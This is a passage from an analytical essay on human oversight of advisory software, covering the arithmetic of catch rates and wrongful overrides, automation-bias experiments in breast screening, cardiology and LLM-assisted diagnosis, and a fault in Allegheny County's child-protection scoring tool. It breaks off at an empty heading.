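Suppose the program is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and a supervisor catches 60 per cent of its errors. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 12 of the 20 errors. The other 980 recommendations are correct, and if she wrongly overrides more than 12 of them, or about 1.2 per cent, she does more harm than good. If she wrongly overrides 0.5 per cent of them, the overall failure rate is 1.3 per cent. If she wrongly overrides 3 per cent, it is 3.7 per cent, nearly twice the program's own rate.

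The limit becomes stricter as the program improves. If the program were wrong in only 0.2 per cent of cases and she still caught 60 per cent of its errors, she would cause more failures than she prevented if she overruled more than about one correct recommendation in 830.

If a decision has only two possible answers, a supervisor who rejects the wrong one is left with the right one. But an engine fault can have more than two possible diagnoses, so a pilot could reject a wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one, which would not count as a catch.

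The condition also treats all errors as equally harmful. If an uncaught error did ten times as much harm as a wrongful override, the limit in the first example would rise from 1.2 to 12 per cent. A rule that mentions only one kind of error can make the other kind more common. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the AI Act's focus on automation bias may encourage providers to design systems that lead supervisors to overcorrect, which would raise *o* as well as *c*.

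A person supervising a program should do better than the program alone and at least as well as they would without it. The hospital doctors made more dangerous mistakes once they had a diagnostic program to supervise. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for the most demanding standard of oversight, which is that person and program together can do better than either alone.

### A film reader and a computer aid as one system

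The formula is a simple case of the model that Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi present in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003). They studied a computer aid for breast screening, which marks features on an X-ray film for the reader to examine. The reader then decides whether to recall the woman for tests. Their model covers only missed cancers, so all its probabilities refer to women who have cancer. The aid fails when it marks none of the features that indicate the cancer.

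They first tried a model in which readers used the aid as intended. A reader would examine the film alone, then look at the aid's marks and give each marked feature the same attention as those she had noticed herself. A cancer would go unnoticed only if she missed it and the aid did not mark it, although she could still misjudge a feature that she had noticed or the aid had marked.

Strigini and colleagues rejected this model. Readers may notice and judge features in a single step, which would make the two error rates hard for researchers to measure. The marks might also change how readers judge a feature or how carefully they search.

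Their other model makes no assumption about how the aid affects the reader. For each type of film, let *q* be the probability that the aid fails, *b* the probability that the reader misses the cancer when the aid has failed, and *a* the probability that she misses it when the aid has marked it. The probability of a missed cancer is

*qb* + (1 − *q*)*a*

This is the earlier formula, with *q* for *m*, *b* for 1 − *c* and *a* for *o*. The overall rate is the average over all types of film, weighted by how common each type is. Strigini and colleagues illustrated it with figures of realistic size that did not describe a real product.

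| | Easy films | Difficult films |
|---|---|---|
| Share of films in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of films in the clinic | 90% | 10% |
| Aid fails | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses the cancer if the aid fails | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses the cancer if the aid marks it | 14% | 40% |
| Cancers missed | 14.3% | 60.5% |

Readers would miss 23.5 per cent of cancers in the trial but 18.9 per cent in the clinic, only because the trial contained more difficult films.

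In the model, a better aid would help mainly on difficult films. Making the aid fail a tenth as often on easy films would reduce missed cancers in the clinic only from 18.9 to 18.7 per cent, although nine films in ten are easy. The same improvement on difficult films would reduce them to 17.1 per cent. On easy films, a correct mark lowers the reader's chance of missing the cancer by only 4 percentage points, compared with 50 on difficult ones. Even an aid that never failed would leave 16.6 per cent of cancers missed, because readers sometimes dismiss what it marks.

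Strigini and colleagues call the difference *b* − *a* an "importance index", but they warn that a large value does not prove that the aid influences the reader. Suppose that half the films in a group are clear and half are blurred. The aid fails on 10 per cent of the clear films and 70 per cent of the blurred ones. The reader ignores the aid, and misses 10 per cent of the cancers on clear films and 90 per cent on blurred ones. She will miss 80 per cent of the cancers that the aid fails to mark and only 30 per cent of those it marks. The difference is 50 points, the same as for the difficult films in the table, even though the aid has no effect on her.

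#### From the trial to the clinic

A hospital may have trouble predicting its own results from a trial. Fewer than 1 per cent of screened women have cancer. To keep a trial short, researchers include a much higher proportion of women with cancer, which may change how readers behave. Readers also differ in skill, and with experience they may become complacent about the aid or better at noticing its failures. The hospital may also use different film from the trial or adjust the aid's settings.

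An analyst can allow for a different mix of films by changing the weights. Changes in the readers are harder to handle because they alter *a* and *b*, and the analyst has to estimate the new values from research on similar tasks. Strigini and colleagues still preferred this to relying only on large trials under realistic conditions, which may be impossible to run. They thought the model should work best for small changes. For example, readers might not notice that an aid had begun to miss fewer cancers, because they see so few of its misses.

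### Why error rates cannot be multiplied

Multiplying a program's error rate by a person's gives the rate at which both are wrong only if their errors are independent. For example, if the program is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and the person in 5 per cent, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.1 per cent of cases. If person and program find the same cases hard, both can be wrong much more often.

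| Cases | Share of cases | Program wrong | Person wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 11% | 41% | 4.51% |
| All | 100% | 2% | 5% | 0.46% |

Within each group, the errors are independent, so multiplying the two error rates gives the correct rate of joint failure. Across all cases, however, the person and the program are both wrong 0.46 per cent of the time, nearly five times the product of their average error rates. The extra 0.36 percentage points are the covariance of the two error rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together from case to case. If the program's error rate had been higher where the person's was lower, the covariance would have been negative, and the rate of joint failure would have been below that product.

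The person is right in 77 per cent of the cases where the program is wrong. She would be right in 95 per cent of them if her errors were independent of the program's, but 11 of every 20 program errors occur in hard cases.

Even the 77 per cent figure depends on the advice not influencing her. If seeing the advice cut her catch rate to 60 per cent, the program's uncaught errors would cause failures in 0.8 per cent of cases. That is eight times the first estimate, and it excludes any failures from wrongful overrides.

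Those overrides could easily matter more. If she always kept her own answer, she would correct 77 per cent of the program's errors, but she would also overrule it in the 4.54 per cent of cases where only she was wrong. The failure rate would then be her own 5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the program alone. It would fall to 0.46 per cent only if somebody settled every disagreement correctly.

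### Telling good advice from bad

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, to supervision. The theory separates a supervisor's ability to recognise wrong advice from her general readiness to refuse advice.

In a simple model, each recommendation looks more or less suspicious to the supervisor, and she refuses those that look more suspicious than some threshold. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but some correct ones look more suspicious than some wrong ones. Her ability to tell them apart, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If *d*′ is zero, she cannot tell them apart.

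Suppose that *d*′ is 2.5, that suspicion follows a bell curve in both groups, and that the program is wrong in 2 per cent of cases. The same supervisor could get very different results by changing only her threshold:

| How readily she refuses | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readily | 84% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Less readily | 60% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Rarely | 38% | 0.25% | 1.5% |

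She does best in the last row, where she catches the fewest errors. The first row would be best if an uncaught error did 100 times as much harm as a wrongful override. A catch rate therefore means little without the wrongful override rate. The failure rate is not enough on its own either, because a supervisor who approved everything would also have a failure rate of 2.0 per cent. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar point about AI aids for analysts, where similar overall performance can hide different patterns of error.

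Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a signal detection model on ten sets of existing data, which covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The model assumes that a person forms an answer first and reconsiders it only if the program disagrees. Let *h* be the person's own error rate, *g* the probability that she switches to the program's answer when it is right and she is wrong, and *f* the probability that she switches when it is wrong and she is right. If their errors are independent, then

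*c* = (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) and *o* = *h*(1 − *g*)

A supervisor can miss an error because she made the same one herself or because the program's advice led her to abandon the right answer. Better training in the task would reduce the first problem but not necessarily the second.

On average, people switched to the program's answer in 34 per cent of disagreements where it was right and 20 per cent of those where it was wrong, which corresponds to a *d*′ of only about 0.4. Berger and colleagues concluded that people were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and that they were too reluctant to change their minds, given that the programs were right 77 per cent of the time. Explaining the advice did not consistently reduce either problem.

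#### Asking a second person

Berger and colleagues proposed keeping the program's answer from the person. If the person and the program agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the advice decides. Using the same data, the researchers calculated that in all ten sets this method would have been more accurate than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. It would have needed a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases.

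The method is less reassuring for safety-critical decisions, because it was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice when the program was wrong. The second person rejected the program's wrong answer in only 47 per cent of disagreements, whereas people who received advice kept their own correct answer in 80 per cent. The program's errors tended to occur in cases that people also found difficult.

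If the errors of the program and two equally skilled people were independent, the method would fail in about 0.4 per cent of cases. With the invented mix of easy and hard cases, it fails in about 2.2 per cent, slightly more than the program alone, because two people who both struggle with the hard cases will often outvote the program when it is right.

### Why catch rates are hard to measure

Researchers can measure a catch rate only on recommendations that turn out to be wrong. If a supervisor catches 12 of 20 errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent. Even if she catches all 20, she could still be missing about one error in seven in the long run, by the same arithmetic as the 3/*p* rule for testing software. To measure a catch rate of around 60 per cent to within 5 points, researchers need about 370 wrong recommendations.

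| Program's error rate | Recommendations needed | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18,500 | 6 months |
| 0.2% | 185,000 | 5 years |
| 0.02% | 1,850,000 | 51 years |

Measuring the share of an algorithm's errors that a supervisor catches also requires finding the errors she missed. A hospital that investigates only the recommendations she refused will find only the errors she caught, so her catch rate will appear to be 100 per cent.

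#### Rarer errors may be easier to miss

A lower error rate can also reduce the catch rate, even if the supervisor is no less careful. Suppose her ability stays at a *d*′ of 2.5 and she always chooses the threshold that gives the fewest failures. When one recommendation in 20 is wrong, she catches 53 per cent of the errors. At one in 50 she catches 38 per cent, and at one in 500 only 11 per cent. When nearly all the advice is correct, most of what looks suspicious is a false alarm, so she needs stronger evidence before refusing a recommendation.

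Experiments on visual search often find that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1 per cent of bags contained one as when half did. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51 per cent of the cancerous ones. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because they all leaned towards answering "not cancerous".

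But in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, people were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy. These experiments also tested people searching images, not checking a program's advice, so they do not show how much rarity would lower a supervisor's catch rate.

#### Planting errors

If researchers planted an error in one of every 20 recommendations, they would have 370 errors after 7,400 recommendations, which would take 74 days at 100 a day. They would know the right answer to each one, so they would not have to search for the errors the supervisor missed. In a working hospital or control room, the software would have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it.

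However, planted errors can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Chen and Howe asked people to search images for a target that was present in 4 per cent of them. In one arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image before reviewers checked the result, and extra images with planted targets raised the share containing a target to 44 per cent. With the planted targets, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms. Neither of two experiments provided convincing evidence that people had become better at distinguishing images with a target from those without one.

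Epping and colleagues found much the same in a field experiment with 290 users of a platform for labelling medical images. Twenty per cent of the images the platform wanted labelled showed cancerous cells. Users also received images with known answers, and feedback on each one. When the share of cancerous cells among the known images rose from 20 to 50 per cent, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

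Planting errors could therefore serve as a safeguard as well as a test, if the extra catches were worth the extra wrongful overrides. Researchers could estimate what the catch rate would be without planted errors by planting them at several rates and measuring how quickly the catch rate falls as they become rarer.

Planted errors must also resemble the program's own. In the invented example with easy and hard cases, suppose researchers planted errors in randomly chosen cases. Nine in ten of those cases would be easy, and a person who relied on her own answer would catch 95 per cent of the planted errors. She would catch only 77 per cent of the program's real errors, because more of those are in hard cases. To get the right figure, researchers would have to put 55 per cent of the planted errors in hard cases, which requires knowing where the program tends to fail.

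The size of the errors matters too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings, 29 per cent of those wrong by two points and 55 per cent of those wrong by four. But they seldom changed their own ratings, even when they had recognised a problem with the AI's. A trial that records only whether supervisors notice errors can therefore overestimate how many they correct.

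## Experiments on whether people catch wrong advice

Researchers can test whether people catch wrong advice by collecting cases on which a real program failed or by writing the wrong advice themselves. Both methods suit medicine, because a biopsy or an agreed diagnosis often establishes the right answer.

### A breast-screening aid that missed cancers

In a British trial, 50 film readers examined 180 sets of mammograms twice, once with a computer aid that marked suspicious features and once without. The aid did not significantly change the share of cancer cases or the share of healthy women that they recalled. But it failed on only about a quarter of the 60 cancers, too few to show how its failures affected the readers.

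For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled a set of cases with more failures by the aid. Of the 60 cases, 30 were cancers. The aid had missed 20 of these, marking nothing on nine and only the wrong places on eleven. Twenty readers from the earlier trial examined the films with the aid and recalled 52 per cent of the cancers, compared with 76 per cent in that trial. To test whether the aid had misled them or the films were unusually hard, the researchers showed the same films without the aid to 19 other readers, who recalled 68 per cent.

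| Films | Correct decisions with the aid | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only wrong places marked | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, nothing marked | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, something marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, nothing marked | 94% | 88% |

Readers who used the aid caught and recalled about 39 per cent of the 20 cancers it missed. Readers without the aid recalled about 57 per cent of the same cancers. The films were hard to read, but the aid seems to have made readers miss more cancers, especially where it marked nothing.

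The aid's makers did not intend an unmarked film to be read as a sign of health. But an earlier evaluation had found about two marks per case on average, most of them false alarms, so a film with no marks may have looked reassuring. Readers may have stopped searching early, and may also have dismissed something suspicious because the aid had not marked it.

Readers with the aid also recalled fewer healthy women, 10 per cent compared with 14 per cent without it, although that difference could be due to chance. A rough calculation from these averages puts *d*′, which measures how well readers could tell the two groups apart, at about 1.3 with the aid and 1.5 without it. Most of the change was therefore that readers with the aid needed stronger evidence before they recalled anyone.

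The comparison was not randomised, because the researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. But the readers with the aid included twice as many radiologists, so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain their lower score. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on film. Excluding them raises the scores for unmarked cancers to 33 per cent with the aid and 54 per cent without it, so the gap remains.

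The readers had also got used to a more reliable aid in the earlier trial, and nobody warned them of the change. Only ten returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before. Staff at a hospital whose aid got worse after an update could be in a similar position.

### An average that hid opposite effects

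Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the British trial's data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013). They found that the lack of a significant difference could be explained without assuming that readers had ignored the aid.

The researchers used readings made without the aid to rate each cancer's difficulty and each reader's ability. A cancer's difficulty was the share of readers who missed it. A reader's ability was the share of cancers she recalled minus the share of healthy women she recalled, so a reader who recalled 85 per cent of cancers and 25 per cent of healthy women would score 0.60. They then fitted two statistical models of the probability that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, one with the aid and one without. The difference between the two models' probabilities is the aid's estimated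 effect.

With the aid, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six strongest readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones.

These effects almost disappear when averaged over all 3,000 decisions that readers made about cancers. The weaker readers made 1,980 decisions about easier cancers, so a gain of 1.6 points means about 32 more correct decisions. The strongest readers made only 90 decisions about harder cancers, so a loss of 14.5 points means about 13 fewer correct decisions. The gain raises the overall average by 1.1 points, and the loss lowers it by 0.4. The harm would be much greater at a hospital that gave its hardest films to its best readers.

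The analysis was exploratory, because Povyakalo and colleagues separated weak from strong readers, and easy from hard cancers, after looking at the results. The estimated loss comes from six readers and 15 cancers, and could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 26 points. Readers with the best scores on one occasion may also have been partly lucky and would have done worse the next time anyway, though the researchers considered this and thought it had little influence. The aid is long out of date, but the same arithmetic could hide harm in a trial of any newer one.

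### How much experience protects people

Later experiments have often used simulated aids. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

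| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would think its junior staff were as safe as its senior staff. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The comparison does not show how they would have rated the same mammograms without a suggestion.

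*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a similar pattern for ear infections. The fictitious aid was right 86 per cent of the time and improved accuracy overall. Medical students were the most likely to follow its wrong advice, then the least experienced doctors.

People with the same training can differ a great deal in how well they catch wrong advice. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. The inaccurate advice made their diagnoses worse, and sizeable groups of both radiologists and less specialised doctors followed it repeatedly.

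Some people also rely on advice much less than others. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists mostly kept to their own opinions and relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. In the article's own pilot experiment, a group made up mostly of nurses judged recommendations for short written cases. They trusted the wrong recommendations less on average, but still accepted half of them. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for counting the recommendations people accept.

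### Language-model advice with planted errors

A language model can support a wrong diagnosis with a fluent argument, which may make the error harder to spot than a missing mark on a film. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to judge their output.

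Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical sources. One group received the model's recommendations unchanged. The other group received recommendations in which the researchers had put deliberate errors for three of the six cases. Examiners marked the diagnoses and the reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The group with unchanged advice scored 84.9 per cent and the group with the errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

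If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

But the trial had no group without advice, so automation bias may not explain all of this loss. Suppose doctors would score 75 per cent on a case unaided and 85 per cent with correct advice. A doctor who recognised and ignored every error would still score 10 points less on the altered cases than a colleague with correct advice. A benefit of about that size is realistic, since a language model raised clinicians' scores by 7 to 10 points in Everett and colleagues' trial. The loss of 28 points is much larger, which suggests that the errors misled some doctors. This comparison is rough because the trials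 used different cases and marking schemes.

#### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to reduce doctors' tendency to accept wrong AI advice. They randomly assigned 72 doctors trained in using AI to two groups and gave them six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. They put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

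One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and each recommendation came with a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The doctors with this "nudge" scored 7.6 points higher, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9.

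This preprint, posted in June 2026, is encouraging, but the score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not measure how often people caught wrong advice. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light adds a second opinion from three other programs, so it is more than a reminder to be careful.

The second opinion may be less useful in a hospital. The researchers, not ChatGPT, wrote the errors, so other language models had a good chance of recognising them. When a language model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make it too, and the light could be green beside wrong advice. A better test would use mistakes that ChatGPT had made.

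### A heart-sound aid that got steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice that an AI aid is failing. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, using the aid and two pictures of each sound. Participants read in the instructions that the aid had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests.

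In fact, the researchers had edited its advice. The advice was right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with pictures from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

In the first block of ten, participants were right 81 per cent of the time, but they would have scored 90 per cent by always following the aid. They must therefore have overridden between 10 and 21 per cent of its correct advice, depending on how often they caught its one error.

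In the last block, participants with the aid were right 58 per cent of the time. Since all the advice in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, this is also the rate at which they caught wrong advice. Participants who classified sounds without the aid did better.

#### Judging before seeing the advice

Half the participants saw the aid's advice before they heard the sound. The other half classified the sound first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. The researchers expected classifying first to help, because a person who has already formed a view should be less likely to adopt the aid's.

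Judging before seeing the aid's advice showed no benefit. In the last block, participants who judged first caught 52 per cent of the errors, compared with 65 per cent for the others, though with only 24 people in each group, a gap of this size in a single block could be chance. The first answers of those who judged first did not become significantly less accurate as the aid got worse, so many of them must have had the right answer and then given it up.

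They lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the aid. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had read about the 96 per cent accuracy blamed themselves when they disagreed with the aid.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without being asked that the aid had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 reported it. People can evidently catch half of an aid's errors without realising that the whole system has failed. A hospital that compared advice with outcomes across many doctors would be more likely to notice the failure.

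The aid in the experiment went from nearly perfect to always wrong within 40 cases, which real aids rarely do. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, and the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so we can't tell how much the pictures contributed to the result there.

### What the average of many experiments shows

Vaccaro and colleagues gathered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared performance using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference to these results.

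One set of experiments in the review tested people on three tasks: recognising fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Each task used the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better by always copying the AI. On the birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

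The mammography results are a reason not to rely on this. When readers used the aid, the most skilled had the largest drop in detection of hard-to-spot cancers, which the aid also tended to miss.

#### People who never learn whether they were right

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported these experiments. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which of their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

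The reanalysis compared the performance of people working with AI to that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A positive figure means the combination did better than either alone.

| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Those with explanations of the advice | −0.31 | 0.30 |

An explanation may be persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong. People who find out the right answer after each case can learn which explanations to distrust, but people without this feedback can judge an explanation only by how persuasive it is. This would account for the figures, but the evidence is not strong. Only the −0.31 figure is clearly different from zero, and none of the 74 papers randomly varied whether people received feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

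Even people who see outcomes do not always catch wrong advice. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues with an imaginary disease. An AI had classified patients as either highly sensitive to a treatment or not. In one experiment, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors who saw the results still judged it more effective for the patients the AI had called highly sensitive. In the other, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, and the doctors did not notice that it was useless. The doctors had to infer from many patients' outcomes that the AI's classification was wrong, which is much harder than seeing the correct answer after each case. In practice, doctors usually have to make this kind of inference, if they learn the outcomes at all.

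### Which remedies raise the catch rate

Attempts to make people rely on AI only when appropriate have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments that measured such reliance, reports seven positive effects, five negative ones and six cases with no explicit effect.

A remedy can raise the catch rate by making people reject more advice, both right and wrong. Suppose a remedy raises the share of wrong advice that people catch from 50 to 60 per cent, and the share of correct advice that they reject from 2 to 4 per cent. In a trial where half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, people would catch 50 more wrong recommendations and reject 10 more correct ones. In a hospital where 20 of 1,000 are wrong, they would catch two more wrong recommendations and reject about 20 more correct ones. The remedy would look good in the trial but do harm in use, and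 a single overall score would not show this.

| Remedy | Result | Did it raise the catch rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | 52% of errors caught, compared with 65% | No |
| Explanations | No significant change in average performance | Not shown; feedback may be necessary |
| Confidence displays | No significant change in average performance | Not shown |
| Accuracy ratings from other programs | Scores 7.6 points higher | Perhaps, but the score mixes right and wrong advice |
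| General warnings | Film readers with a warning still missed cancers | Unknown, as every reader had the warning |
| Training in the use of AI | Trained doctors still lost 14 points | Unknown, as every doctor had the training |
| Planted errors | More targets found, but more false alarms | Yes, in image searches, by lowering the threshold |

None of these remedies has yet been shown to make people catch more wrong advice without also making them reject more correct advice. In the image searches, planted errors seem only to have made people more willing to disagree with the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

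Having people make their own judgement before they see the advice may still be worth the extra time. It leaves a record of their initial answer, so an organisation can count how often the advice changed a right answer to a wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

Explanations can make it harder for people to catch wrong advice. In the experiment with New York apartments, people who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes. Feedback might change this, but finding out would require a randomised trial that tests feedback and explanations together.

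Confidence displays can help only if the program reports lower confidence when it is wrong. Some programs do not. The image-recognition network, for example, misclassified pictures with 98.7 per cent confidence. The traffic light avoids this weakness by using other programs' answers, as long as those programs do not make the same mistakes. A general accuracy figure does little to help people judge a particular case, and in the heart-sound experiment it may have made them trust the aid too much.

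Warnings have the same limitation when they are general. Before the British mammography trial, readers learned how often the aid placed marks and saw examples of inappropriate ones. They were also supposed to look at each film before seeing the marks. This may have taught them to ignore false marks, but it gave them little reason to doubt the aid when it left a film unmarked. A warning that the aid is sometimes wrong applies equally to every recommendation, so it can make a supervisor more suspicious but doesn't tell her which recommendations to check. Warnings need to be specific to the case, for example that the aid does badly on dense breast tissue.

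Training in using AI may be less useful than skill at the task itself. The very experienced radiologists caught wrong advice more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, while doctors who had taken 20 hours of lessons about language models were still prone to errors. But experience was not randomly assigned, and without an untrained group for comparison, it is unclear whether the lessons helped a little or not at all.

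In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound study, Neely (2026) recommends that organisations plant known errors in the work, measure how many their reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. This would give managers a measured catch rate, which they often lack now.

### Limits of the experiments

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a useful aid's would be in ordinary work. Half the advice was wrong for one group in the 2025 trial in Pakistan and for both groups in the trial of the traffic light, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions to the radiologists were wrong. Such frequent errors may lead people to catch a larger share of them than they would in ordinary work. However, the heart-sound participants mostly failed to notice that errors were accumulating, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

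These experiments tested few different errors. The 2025 trial had 44 doctors but only three wrong recommendations, and the heart-sound catch rate comes from ten recordings. Recruiting more doctors would not solve this, because the results would still depend on how easy those few errors were to recognise.

Experiments that use written cases and recordings may underestimate how much wrong advice doctors would catch in a clinic. A doctor with a real patient can repeat an examination, ask another question or order a test when the advice seems odd. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could not check the patient's pulse or blood pressure. But a written case also provides relevant facts that a busy doctor might never have obtained.

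Most participants worked for a single session in quiet conditions. According to an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, time pressure would probably make errors from automation bias worse in practice. Single-session experiments also don't measure how well people catch wrong advice after a year in which the aid has nearly always been right.

Finally, no patient was at risk. When a missed cancer could kill someone, a doctor may check the advice more carefully than she would in an experiment. But she may also follow it more readily, if she expects a mistake to be harder to defend when she overruled the program than when she agreed with it.

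## What happened when supervised advisory systems were put to use

In real work, researchers can rarely give people wrong advice on purpose. They have to wait for a program to make a mistake, or compare places and periods with and without it. Such comparisons can show whether people did better with the program, but they seldom show how many of its errors people caught.

### A fault in a child-protection tool

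Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, except where the law leaves them no choice. They have the caller's account and hundreds of items in the county's records on the family. In August 2016, the county added a program that uses these records to score, from 1 to 20, how likely each child is to be placed outside the home and how likely the child is to be reported again. It displays the highest score. If any child scored 18 or more for placement, the program marked the report for mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

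Because of a fault in the program, some of its database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to make a comparison that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. They recalculated the scores from the correct data, so they knew both the score a worker had seen and the score she should have seen. If workers had relied only on the displayed score, then among families shown the same score, they would have investigated the same share of those with wrong scores as of those with correct ones.

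| What the program displayed | Share that workers investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory investigation, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory investigation, by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, but the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, and the correct score was the same or lower | About 30% |

Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the third-row families they visited, compared with 15 per cent of those in the fourth row, so the workers' extra suspicion was often justified.

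They also took the program into account. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among families whose correct score called for mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

#### What the workers could see

The workers still had the call and could open the county's records, which showed the family's real history even when the program had counted it as zero. They had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The program gave them a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation, such as a list of the inputs, might have exposed the false zeros or persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

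Apparently the workers corrected many individual scores without realising the program was faulty. The doctors and students in the heart-sound experiment did much the same.

#### What the study cannot settle

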